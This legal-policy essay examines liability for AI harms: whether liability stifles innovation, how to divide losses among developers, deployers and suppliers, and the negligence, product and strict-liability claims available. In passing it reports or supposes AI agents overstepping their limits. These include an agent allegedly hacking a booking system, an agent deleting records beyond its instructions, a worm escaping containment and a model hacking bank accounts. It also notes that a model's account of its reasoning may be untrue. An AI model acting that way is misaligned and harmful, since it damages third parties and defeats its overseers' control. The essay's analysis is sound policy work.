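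Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, makes a broader version of the objection that does not depend on who captures the benefits. Ball thinks American innovation has flourished where the law limited liability, as with COVID vaccines, SpaceX launches, mobile phone towers and social media. Software, by contrast, has escaped most liability because courts have traditionally reserved tort claims for physical harm and software companies disclaim nearly everything else in their terms of service. Ball credits software with most of the country's innovation and growth over the last two decades and warns that tort liability could bring this to "a dramatic halt".

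Ball does not think AI companies can keep this protection unchanged. He proposes, among other things, that AI systems acting for the developer and its business customer negotiate a contract for each use, with terms that depend on the danger. A florist would get generous protection from the developer, and a hospital would get less. In exchange for taking part, developers would be shielded from tort claims. Ball says that the contracts could provide for compensating outsiders, but that the system would not be suited to catastrophes.

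Ball's examples show that some successful technologies had legal protection, but not how those technologies would have fared without it or how many unprotected technologies also succeeded. A commenter on the essay objected that bystanders sign no contract, and that leaving them to bear a loss is also a policy choice. Ball answered that people concerned with AI safety overemphasize harm to bystanders relative to the ordinary risks that businesses face.

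Weil has three replies to the worry about innovation. The first is that liability discourages a project only when its expected harm approaches its benefits, which is when society should want developers to be cautious. The table supports this for software and customer service, where the developer continues under either rule. The reply does not settle the case of the diagnoses, where the developer withdraws even though the benefits exceed the harm.

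The second reply is that cases like the diagnoses are not typical. In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil writes that developers and their customers "largely capture the benefits" of more capable AI, while third parties bear most of the risk. Those benefits include what customers gain above the price they pay, which developers do not collect. Such gains matter less to the objection than benefits to outsiders, since a customer who gains a lot from a system will usually accept a higher price. But a developer that cannot charge each customer a different price will lose some of those who gain only a little. Weil also gives no estimate of how much AI benefits people who buy nothing. They may get very little of the value of a system that answers emails, but they could get most of the value of one that finds new drugs or mathematical proofs.

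Weil's third reply is that if outsiders do benefit, the government should subsidise the useful work with grants, tax credits or prizes and leave liability as it is. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) and *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) both take this position. In the example, a $10 million subsidy for the diagnoses would make them profitable again. The developer would have the same incentive to buy the safeguard, because it would still pay for accidents.

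Ramakrishnan answers that no legislature could make the subsidy precise enough. Paying a developer to build AI in general gives it no reason to let the model answer a particular medical question if a wrong answer could cost it millions and a refusal costs it nothing. The government would have to reward specific abilities in specific circumstances, and it is unlikely to know enough to do this well.

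This argument is good for individual answers but weaker for whole uses, such as diagnosis or vaccine research, which a government can identify and already supports. A negligence rule is also a crude way to reward useful work. In the example, it relieves the developer of liability for $20 million of expected harm from every use, whether outsiders gain $10 million from that use or nothing. This is in effect a subsidy whose size depends on how dangerous the product remains, and the people who are hurt bear the losses. A court could judge some risks more justified than others, but it would need much of the knowledge that Ramakrishnan says the government lacks.

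Weil also concedes that liability does too little to encourage safety research. A developer that discovers how to make AI systems safer will find it hard to stop rivals from using the idea, so it bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. Making it pay for its own accidents does not change this, and Weil supports prizes and other subsidies for such research.

### Competitors who face no liability

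A related worry is that liability would handicap the companies it applies to. In the example, a developer under strict liability has to recover $40 million a year from each use: $20 million for the safeguard and $20 million for expected damages. A rival that no court can reach pays neither and can charge $40 million less. If the customers move to the rival, the expected harm rises from $20 million back to $80 million.

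The risk that developers will move abroad to avoid liability depends on whether the law applies based on where the company is located or where the harm occurs. If a country holds every developer liable for harm that occurs there, moving the headquarters abroad does not help, since foreign developers that want to sell in the country face the same rule. Weil notes, however, that victims may struggle to enforce a judgment against a developer with few assets in their country, as they already do with many cyberattacks. Weil proposes treaties under which courts would enforce one another's liability judgments. Even without them, a foreign developer with a large business in the country has something to lose there. The main gap is a company abroad that publishes an open-weight model and has no property in the country, because a court there may be able to enforce a judgment only against the deployer.

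The same worry arises between American states. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) responds to Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who supported a federal ban on state AI regulation because he expected differing state liability rules to stifle innovation and hurt smaller developers. The incentive argument justifies part of the burden on small developers, since their models can do as much damage as a large company's. But it doesn't justify the legal cost of learning fifty sets of rules, which makes nobody safer and is about the same for a start-up as for a large company.

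A race between companies can weaken the incentive even if they all face the same liability. Suppose three more months of testing would prevent $60 million of expected harm, but the first company to release will win a market worth $500 million in profit. Each company would rather release now and accept the extra damages. Most of the $500 million would go to one of them even if they all waited, so society takes on the added risk for little gain. Weil acknowledges that winner-take-all races can distort the market in ways that liability for harm does not fully correct.

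### What liability did to innovation

The fear that liability stifles innovation is much older than AI. The business scholar Michael Porter, who studied more than 100 industries, wrote in 1990 that American product liability was so extreme and uncertain that it held innovation back. The few studies that have tested this with large samples found results more favourable to liability than Porter's view.

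The economists Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore published the first such test in 1993. They compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s and found that companies that spent more on liability insurance also spent a larger share of their revenue on research and development. Their estimates implied that liability raised research spending by about 15% at its average level but reduced it at very high levels. They argued that research spending rose because liability gives companies a reason to invent safer products. But the study compared different companies at around the same time, so the pattern might instead have arisen because industries with new and risky products had both high insurance costs and large research budgets.

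The clearest evidence of damage from liability comes from medical implants. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, studied what happened after Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 because its products had failed. Patients could no longer collect from Vitek, so many sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer. Similar lawsuits over silicone breast implants followed. DuPont and similar suppliers had long warned implant makers that testing the implants was the makers' responsibility. After the lawsuits, one supplier after another stopped selling to makers of all kinds of implants.

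Galasso and Luo used American medical device patents from 1985 to 1995 to compare implants with other devices before and after the bankruptcy. They left out jaw and breast implants so that the failures of those products would not distort the result. Implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices. The two groups had followed similar trends before 1990, and the gap widened as more suppliers left. US approvals of new implants fell too. Patenting by American implant makers also fell relative to that of foreign implant makers, which had better access to foreign suppliers. This gives some support to the worry about competitors abroad.

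Patenting in polymers, the suppliers' own field of research, did not decline, even at DuPont, presumably because implants had always been a tiny part of its business. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers of materials from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting began a gradual recovery four or five years later. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the lost devices at at least $4.1 billion a year. They did not subtract the benefit of any injuries avoided, so the figure does not show that the lawsuits did more harm than good.

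The economists expected the same problem in AI, where the industry has a similar structure. A large developer sells a general-purpose model to many industries, and small companies turn it into specialised products. If a start-up's medical product injures people and the start-up goes bankrupt, the victims will seek compensation from the developer. The developer may then forbid all medical uses, because doing so would lose it little revenue and cost less than making them safe.

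But DuPont sold a plain material and had no say in how Vitek designed a jaw joint, whereas the developer of an AI model determines much of how the finished product behaves. The developer can test the model for medical errors and, if it runs the model on its own servers, can fix it after the sale. The 1998 exemption is therefore a better precedent for protecting suppliers of chips and cloud computing than for protecting developers. The study is also a warning about uncertain liability, because a supplier that cannot estimate what it will owe, and so cannot add it to the price, may leave the market.

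Two other studies by the same economists found effects on the kind of innovation as well as the amount. Their 2017 study, summarised in the 2019 paper, found that medical device patenting fell significantly in American states that had limited doctors' liability for malpractice, apparently because doctors who faced fewer lawsuits had less reason to buy equipment that prevents injuries. Their later study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024), looked at lawsuits against device makers themselves. Companies introduced fewer new products in the categories the lawsuits concerned, but not in others, and their patenting did not slow. The lawsuits also appeared to lead companies to develop safer devices.

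These findings should apply to AI where buyers can recognise a safer product and would want one because they are liable themselves. A hospital choosing between two diagnostic systems is in roughly the same position as the doctors. The findings are less informative about harm to strangers, since most people injured by medical devices are patients who agreed to their use. A regulator also approves the riskier medical devices before sale, so the studies measure what liability adds to regulation, not what it would do alone.

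### What liability did to safety

Ball also doubts the other half of the incentive argument. In the exchange under his essay, he mentions a wide empirical literature that casts doubt on whether tort liability leads companies to take precautions at all. This is hard to reconcile with his fear that liability would halt innovation, because a company that ignores the threat of lawsuits would not cancel products over it. Both claims can be true if companies respond by leaving a market instead of improving their products, as the suppliers of implant materials did. Ramakrishnan cites studies in which damage to a company's reputation from a lawsuit deterred it more than the money it had to pay. If this is also true of AI developers, the simple model understates the deterrent effect of lawsuits, at least when they reveal embarrassing facts.

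Small aircraft provide an unusually clean test of how liability affects care. By the early 1980s, American manufacturers faced as many as 900 lawsuits a year, some over aircraft that were decades old, and two of the best-known, Cessna and Beech, stopped making small planes because of liability. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended manufacturers' liability for planes with fewer than 20 seats once they were more than 18 years old, which immediately applied to about 65% of the fleet. Cessna and Beech resumed production soon after the law passed, and by 2001 the number of lawsuits had fallen to 80 a year.

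*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) used the age limit to isolate the behaviour of owners and pilots. A manufacturer decides how safe a model is when designing it and can do little about a particular plane when it turns 18. If accidents change at that age by more than gradual ageing would explain, the people flying the plane must have changed their behaviour. According to an earlier version of the study, the data covered 20,000 aircraft between 1982 and 2003. Half were chosen because they had been in an accident, and the sample was then weighted to match the whole fleet.

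Small-plane accidents became about 13.6% less likely after the manufacturers' liability ended, according to a published estimate by economists quoted in Mother Jones' *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* (2013). The economists attributed the reduction largely to modest changes in how much and what kind of flying people did. Owners who could no longer sue the manufacturer flew less often and less at night, and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans.

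This result fits Shavell's model well, even though it seems at first to contradict the case for making manufacturers pay. The loss moved from manufacturers to owners, and the owners then took more care and flew less. The study cannot show whether manufacturers became less careful, because its design holds their decisions constant. An aircraft maker that expects to escape liability after 18 years might build its next model a little less durably, and the effects would appear only decades later.

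Who should pay for an AI accident depends on who can prevent it. A deployer controls an AI agent much as a pilot controls a plane when it decides which passwords the agent receives and whether anyone supervises it. If the developer paid for every loss, deployers would have less reason to be careful about either. Someone whose house lies under the flight path controls neither the plane nor how often it flies. Making that person bear the loss prevents no accidents, and it removes a financial reason for the pilot and the manufacturer to prevent them.

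## Dividing responsibility among developers, deployers and users

When several organisations contribute to an accident, the developer can blame the deployer for misusing the model, the deployer can blame the model, and both can insist that nobody could have predicted what happened. Philosophers and social scientists have described three ways in which this can leave no one responsible. Only one of them gives a company a real defence against paying damages, and only under a negligence rule.

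### Many hands, responsibility gaps and crumple zones

In 1980 the political philosopher Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. In the 1990s the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. No single mistake by one person explains the injuries, because the machine's maker had reused old software, left out the hardware locks that had protected patients on earlier models, and been slow to believe reports of accidents.

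*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes the same problem in AI agents and opens with a harmless case. Anthropic's model Claude ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Anthropic had trained the model, the newspaper had let it run the machine, and the people using it could easily talk it into bad deals.

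The parties also know different things. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes developers as knowing their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use the models. The organisation that uses a system knows its own work best, but may never hear of those weaknesses, often because suppliers keep them confidential. Other risks appear only when a system's parts run together. The paper concludes that putting the full regulatory burden on any one party would make that party liable for matters outside its knowledge and control.

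When many contributors share the blame for a harm, there is good reason to divide the cost of compensation among them, but not to leave it with the victim. If ten contributors each escaped liability because a tenth of the blame was too little to pay for, the victim, who contributed nothing, would bear the whole loss. Nissenbaum drew a similar conclusion, recommending that people separate who must answer for a failure from who must compensate for it, and that makers of defective consumer software face strict liability. The developer of an AI system remains responsible even if some contributions, such as those of a blogger whose posts ended up in the training data, are too small to count.

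The responsibility gap could arise even if a single person built and used the machine. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that people can fairly be held responsible only for what they can foresee and control. A machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted, and then, by his standard, nobody can fairly be held responsible. Agents fit this description well because, as Reed and colleagues point out, they choose how to pursue the goals their users set.

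This gap exists in negligence law, because a company is careless only if it ignored a risk it should have foreseen. But under strict liability a company can owe money for an accident that nobody foresaw, as the government did in the drydock case, so Matthias was wrong to conclude that the gap ruled out liability as well as blame. Contract law already has a rule of this kind. Reed and colleagues cite a model law from the United Nations' trade law commission that holds the user of an automated contracting system to the deals it makes, unless the other side knew or should have realised that the system was acting in an unintended way.

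When an automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame despite having had little power to prevent the failure, which protects the system and the company behind it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In March 2018, a test car that Uber was running in self-driving mode killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

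The driver deserved some of that blame, but Uber had designed a job that required a person to watch a machine for hours and react within seconds when it failed. Elish's idea is a reason to look beyond the person closest to the accident when deciding who should pay. That happened in Tempe, where Uber reached a settlement with the woman's relatives within two weeks.

### The cheapest cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that when several parties could be made to pay for an accident, the loss should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. If a developer can prevent $10 million of expected harm for $2 million and a deployer would need $5 million to do the same, making the developer liable instead of the deployer saves $3 million.

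If the developer and the deployer could bargain freely and knew all the facts, it would not matter which one was liable, because a liable deployer would pay the developer to take the cheaper precaution. Li and colleagues explain that this often fails with AI because companies along the supply chain have different information and many victims have no contract with any of them. They report that an EU expert group recommended in 2019 that losses fall on whoever can avoid or insure against them most cheaply. But the company that can avoid a loss most cheaply may not be the one that can insure against it most cheaply.

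In *Who should be held liable for AI's harms?*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) used the principle to argue against making developers pay. Nobody blames an email provider when criminals plan a bank robbery by email, he pointed out, because the provider has no control over the crime. A zoo that leaves the lion's cage unlocked is different, since it could easily have prevented the harm. Cowen placed language models with email, books and maps, and warned that full liability for everything they write would probably bankrupt their developers. He allowed that partial or joint liability might make sense where developers had a simple fix available. His comparison was reasonable for a chatbot that only answers questions, but an agent that holds passwords and sends commands is closer to the lion, and its developer builds many of the safeguards.

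Suppose a retailer tells an AI agent to clear out old orders, and the agent exceeds its instructions by also deleting a supplier's records. For $2 million, the developer could have made the agent ask for confirmation before deleting anything outside its user's own files. If a million customers each had to spend $20 of staff time watching for the same mistake, the total would be $20 million, so the developer is the cheapest cost avoider. But if the retailer had given the agent an administrator's password to the supplier's system that the task did not require, the retailer would be the cheapest cost avoider, because withholding the password would have cost nothing.

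Someone who removes a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, or training it further on their own examples, could have avoided the resulting harm simply by leaving the safeguards in place. The EU's new product liability rules reflect this by treating a company that substantially modifies a product as its manufacturer. But the developer may also have had an easy way to prevent the harm. A developer that sells fine-tuning on its own machines can inspect the examples and test the resulting model. One that publishes an open-weight model has to act before release, for instance by leaving the most dangerous material out of the training data. The developer's precautions matter because the person who removed the safeguards may be anonymous or unable to pay damages, and holding only that person liable would then do little to prevent harm.

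Responsibility may be hard to assign even when a hospital ignores the developer's warnings. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) tell customers of ChatGPT for Healthcare not to analyse medical images with it and not to rely "primarily or solely on the output" when making decisions about a patient. A hospital that uses it to read X-rays anyway knows of the danger and can stop at once, but the developer may be able to make the software refuse X-rays. Writing a warning to check every answer also takes the developer almost no effort, though following it may use up most of the time the hospital hoped to save.

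In all three cases two parties could have prevented the harm, and sometimes both should have tried. Suppose hospitals would cause $12 million of expected harm a year by using a system on scans. The developer could spend $2 million on a filter that catches most scans, and the hospitals could spend $1 million on checks by staff. Each precaution would halve the expected harm, whether or not the other was taken.

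| Precautions | Cost | Remaining expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $12 million | $12 million |
| Developer's filter | $2 million | $6 million | $8 million |
| Hospitals' checks | $1 million | $6 million | $7 million |
| Both | $3 million | $3 million | $6 million |

If a court looks for the single cheapest cost avoider, it will choose the hospitals. They will pay for the checks, the developer will have no reason to add the filter, and the total cost will be $7 million instead of $6 million. Splitting every loss equally gives the same result. Once the hospitals check the output, the $2 million filter would prevent another $3 million of harm but save the developer only $1.5 million.

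A better rule makes the developer pay for the harm unless the hospital was careless, in which case the hospital pays. The hospital then does the checks to avoid liability, and the developer adds the filter because it cuts its expected damages from $6 million to $3 million. Patients receive compensation either way. The rule would also work with the roles reversed, but a court can judge more easily whether a hospital checked its results than whether a developer trained a model well, so it makes sense to apply strict liability to the developer.

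In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff asked which party is better placed to weigh the cost of accidents against the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the answer. When a model has a hidden weakness, that party is usually the developer, though it may be the deployer once the developer has clearly disclosed the weakness.

### Splitting a $100 million loss

Courts often divide a loss by percentages. Suppose an AI agent does $100 million of damage to a third party, and a court assigns 60% of the responsibility to the developer, 30% to the deployer and 10% to the supplier of a software tool that the agent used. The deployer's share is $30 million, but it has only $5 million.

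Under several-only liability, each party owes only its own share. The victim collects $60 million from the developer, $5 million from the deployer and $10 million from the supplier, a total of $75 million. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole $100 million from any one of them that has the money. Whoever pays more than its share can then bring a claim for contribution, seeking reimbursement from the others up to their own shares.

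| Rule | Developer pays | Deployer pays | Tool supplier pays | Victim bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several-only | $60 million | $5 million | $10 million | $25 million |
| Joint and several, victim collects from the developer | $85 million | $5 million | $10 million | $0 |
| Joint and several, victim collects from the supplier | $60 million | $5 million | $35 million | $0 |
| Joint and several, solvent parties share the shortfall | $81.4 million | $5 million | $13.6 million | $0 |

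The deployer owes $25 million more than it can pay, and the rules differ only in who covers that shortfall. In the last row, the developer and the supplier split it 60 to 10, in proportion to their own shares.

The victim has the weakest reason to cover the shortfall. The developer, unlike the victim, chose to do business with a deployer that had $5 million, and could have demanded proof of insurance first. Under several-only liability, the developer owes $60 million whether its customers are rich or poor, so it has no financial reason to ask for that proof. It might even prefer to leave dangerous work to small companies.

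The supplier has a better complaint. If the victim collects from it first, it can end up paying three and a half times its share because of a deployer it may never have dealt with. A supplier that fears this may leave the market, as makers of implant materials did in the 1990s. Sharing the shortfall reduces that risk. Many American states instead limit joint and several liability to defendants with a large share of the responsibility. Texas generally applies it only to those more than 50% responsible. Under the Texas rule, the developer could still have to pay everything, but the supplier would owe no more than $10 million.

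Courts should not assign any share of liability to the AI agent. Under several-only liability, each defendant pays only its own share of the damages. If a court assigned the agent 40% of $100 million in damages, the victim could not collect that $40 million, because the agent owns nothing.

### How contracts move the loss again

Developers' contracts affect who finally pays for harm. For its personal agents, called Dots, OpenAI's service terms (updated on November 13, 2026) state, "You are responsible for actions they take and content they share on your behalf." Users must also provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". But people buy such agents to avoid having to watch them, and they know far less than OpenAI about how the agents fail. If a court relied on this clause to place all the blame on an ordinary user, that user would be in Elish's crumple zone,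 held responsible for a system they had little control over.

Under its terms, OpenAI indemnifies business customers against claims that a model's output infringes someone's intellectual property, unless the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant safety features. This condition gives deployers a reason to leave them on. It would be more useful if it applied to an indemnity for physical damage or hacking, which the terms do not offer.

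Under the May 2025 version of its main business agreement, OpenAI supplied its services "as is", apart from a warranty that they would match their documentation, and generally limited each side's liability to what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. The version in force since January 2026 keeps the twelve-month cap, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, an automated summary from a site that tracks companies' contracts. The 2026 text that ConductAtlas reproduces excludes all liability for unfinished "beta" products: "use at your own risk".

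The 2025 agreement also required customers to indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims over the applications they build, and it exempted this promise from the cap. If the deployer in the example had signed such a contract and paid $200,000 in fees that year, it could normally recover no more than $200,000 from the developer for its own losses. The developer could demand that the deployer reimburse it for everything it had paid the victim, though many courts will enforce such a promise only if it clearly covers the developer's own negligence. This demand would be nearly worthless against a deployer that has $5 million, but it could shift the developer's entire $60 million share to a deployer that is a large bank.

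A bank that understood the risk would ask for a lower price in return for indemnifying the developer, so the developer would still have a reason to make its model safer. If the developer keeps the model's weaknesses confidential, the bank cannot know how large a discount to ask for, and the indemnity mainly weakens the developer's incentive.

These clauses bind only the companies that agreed to them, so a third party who is harmed can still sue the developer for the full loss, and the court will ignore the cap. The contract then affects how the companies divide the loss among themselves.

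### An airline's chatbot and a hiring system

The best-known case against a deployer involved a tiny sum. Jake Moffatt visited Air Canada's website in November 2022 to book a flight after a grandmother's death. Hong and Foster's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)* recounts that the airline's chatbot said customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after flying. Moffatt paid the full fare and applied six days later, but the airline refused because its actual policy did not allow refunds after travel.

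Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for what its chatbot had said. The tribunal wrote that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called this "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). In February 2024, the tribunal held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded $650.88 in damages (Kirsten Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

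The decision rejects the excuse that the machine did it, but it carries little weight as precedent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem only superficially. Moffatt was also the airline's customer, and the tribunal did not have to divide the loss between the airline and whoever had built the chatbot.

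*Mobley v. Workday*, a much larger case in a California federal court, concerns a supplier, Workday, whose software employers use to screen job applications. Derek Mobley and other applicants allege that it discriminated against them by race, age and disability. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed claims to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, meaning that they had delegated part of their work to it. Seyfarth's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024) describes a hypothetical from the ruling in which a vendor designs its software to reject graduates of historically Black colleges, without the knowledge of the employers who use it. If the law applied only to employers, nobody would be liable for that deliberate discrimination.

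Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Lin went further under California law in June 2026, ruling that Workday can be liable for its own conduct as an agent, whether or not the employers are liable too. Both rulings concern what the applicants may try to prove. No court has yet found that the software discriminated against anyone.

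The dispute is now about whether the applicants can sue as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and on November 10, 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse wider ones that could include millions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that the company called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday uses the problem of many hands as a defence, saying that two different companies built the three features in dispute, that each employer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them, and that recruiters choose whom to reject. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

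### Proving who did what

Workday also argues that for the great majority of the 15,000 applicants, there is "no evidence" that its AI features ever scored them. By its account, only 112 of the roughly 600 employers they applied to had enabled a disputed feature, and applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the rest. Because applicants see only the rejection, even a valid claim may fail unless someone kept a record of what the software did with each application.

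A useful record of an agent's actions would include the model version, the instructions the agent received and who gave them, the passwords and permissions it held, every command it sent and every reply, and any human approval or change to the safety settings. In the $100 million example, the record might show that the deployer had switched off a confirmation step, or that the supplier's tool had returned false data, and either finding would change the percentages. When several agents work together, the record has to follow the task from one to the next. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) proposes an auditable chain from the original data to the final effect, with a separate entry for every handoff between agents.

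An agent's explanation after the fact cannot replace other evidence of why it acted. A language model will give a plausible account of its reasoning, but Reed and colleagues warn that the account need not be true.

The companies that could be liable usually hold these records. In a lawsuit against Google over a 13-year-old's use of its chatbot Gemini, the family relies on logs from the girl's school computer. According to Bot Mutiny, these logs contain Gemini's replies only where the girl pasted or repeated them. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and deployers to keep the logs for at least six months. But Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, and that many agents may not count as high-risk.

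Private companies could also demand records. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) proposes that online platforms should have to admit a user's agent if it meets certain conditions, including auditability, and be free to refuse it otherwise. A developer would then need good logs to guarantee its agent access to customers' accounts, even if no one ever sued.

The EU expert group of 2019 proposed a stronger remedy. If a company fails to log what it should have logged, or refuses the victim reasonable access to the log, the court should presume that the missing record would have proved the victim's point unless the company shows otherwise. A company that kept no logs would then lose the cases it now wins because the victim lacks evidence. One drawback is the loss of privacy, because the full log of an agent that reads someone's email is a copy of their correspondence. A rule could reduce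 this loss by requiring companies to keep commands and permissions for years but message contents for only a few months.

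## When a company must pay: fault, defect and liability without fault

Good records can show what an AI agent did, but a court also needs a rule for deciding whether the company behind it must pay. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a small Australian case in which the choice of rule would matter. A man asked his AI agent to get him a place in a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly broke into the studio's booking system and removed another customer.

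Suppose the intrusion had also corrupted the studio's booking records. The studio spent $30,000 restoring them and lost $20,000 in bookings while it was closed. The displaced customer lost a $25 class. The studio sues the developer, which runs the agent on its own servers. In the United States, where the law on this comes mostly from state courts, the studio could try three claims.

| Claim | What the studio must prove, besides its loss and the cause | Where the claim is weakest |
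|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer failed to take reasonable care | The evidence of carelessness is in the developer's files |
| Product liability | The agent was a product and had a defect | Many courts do not treat software as a product |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | Running such agents is highly dangerous even when everyone is careful | Millions of people use agents, and most do no damage |

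### Negligence

The studio first has to show that the developer owed it a duty of care. American law imposes a general duty to avoid injuring people or damaging their property. That duty extends to anyone the activity foreseeably endangers, with or without a contract. The developer could answer that nobody would expect a request for a fitness class to end in hacking, but that argument has become hard to believe. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the exact way it happens. They add that published incidents have put companies on notice that agents may exceed their instructions.

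Next comes the breach of that duty. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand wrote that leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of an accident without it and L the loss. Suppose a filter that stops agents from exploiting security flaws costs $3 million a year. Without it, the developer's agents commit about 200 intrusions a year that cost their victims $50,000 each, or $10 million in total. Leaving out the filter was therefore careless. If the developer had installed the filter and this agent had found a way around it, the studio would probably lose.

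Courts rarely have such precise figures. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), courts treat the violation of a safety law or an industry standard as strong evidence of carelessness. Complying with regulations counts in a company's favour but does not normally protect it from liability.

The studio must also prove that the filter would have stopped this intrusion and that the law covers losses of this kind. If the court regards corrupted records as damaged property, the studio can claim the $30,000, and probably the $20,000 too, because the closure followed from that damage. If the court regards the records as mere information, both sums are purely financial losses, which negligence law usually does not compensate. The displaced customer's $25 is a purely financial loss in either case.

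A negligence claim over the July incident might have a better chance of succeeding. Two years earlier, van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a company whose researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm. The worm escapes the test environment through a weakness in the company's containment and damages millions of machines. They considered it plausible that existing negligence law would make the company pay. They also imagined a model that hacks into bank accounts after a user tells it to make money. They thought the developer could be liable in that case too, if it had failed to guard against such hacking.

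The same article warns that negligence liability can discourage a company from looking for risks. A developer that investigates a risk and records its findings creates evidence that plaintiffs could use against it. If it never looks, it has less to disclose, although a court may still decide that it should have looked. Legislators could require companies to investigate and document risks, or count such records in a company's favour. They could also replace negligence with strict liability for certain risks, so that evidence of what the company knew would matter less.

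### Defective products

Product liability would let the studio base its case on a defect in the agent instead of the developer's conduct. But van der Merwe and colleagues found in 2024 that American courts had seldom decided whether software is a product, and that those that had most often said it was not unless it came inside a physical object. An agent that runs on the developer's servers and changes with each update looks even more like a service than a program on a disk does.

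If the court accepts that the agent is a product, the studio has to identify one of three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a crack in a single bottle, and the maker is liable no matter how careful it was. A design defect affects every copy, and in many states the plaintiff has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. The third kind is a missing or inadequate warning.

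The studio's best claim is probably for a design defect, with the filter as the alternative design. That claim requires much the same evidence as negligence, because the court again compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. A warning would not have helped, since the studio never saw the agent's instructions for use.

The studio could make the bolder argument that the hack was a manufacturing defect, because the developer intended its agents to obey the law and this one broke it. But every customer's agent runs on the same model, and nothing went wrong in making this particular copy. The agent behaved differently because of its task and an element of chance in how models choose their output. If a court accepted the argument anyway, developers would be strictly liable whenever an agent broke the rules they had published for it, and they might respond by publishing vaguer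 rules.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

The third claim requires neither carelessness nor a defect. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises American case law in its Restatements, which courts often follow. Its second Restatement of tort law lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous. These factors give different results for the two activities below.

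| Factor | Testing hacking agents without safeguards | Running a booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | Yes, judging by the escapes so far | Low for each task |
| Harm likely to be great | Modest so far, but potentially severe | Usually small |
| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | Disputed | Filters and limited permissions remove most of it |
| Not a common activity | A handful of companies do it | Millions of people do it |
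| Unsuitable location | Any network with a path to the internet | Hard to apply |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | Disputed, since tests also improve safeguards | No |

The third Restatement reduces the list to two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. The studio's claim fails the second requirement and probably the first.

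Hugging Face would have a better case. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) uses the July incident as its main example and compares advanced AI with blasting, where debris may land somewhere unexpected despite every precaution. Developers themselves say that models are getting better at hacking and that safeguards are bound to be imperfect. Porcaro concludes that some risk to digital infrastructure will remain whatever developers do, and would consider making the user and the company that hosts the model jointly and severally liable.

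Weil also wants courts to apply this doctrine to advanced AI. The earlier point that nobody knows how to make such systems reliably safe supports the third factor in the table. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Liability for AI Harms*, Weil says he cares less about changing how companies serve their own customers, for example with AI doctors or self-driving cars, than about harm to third parties.

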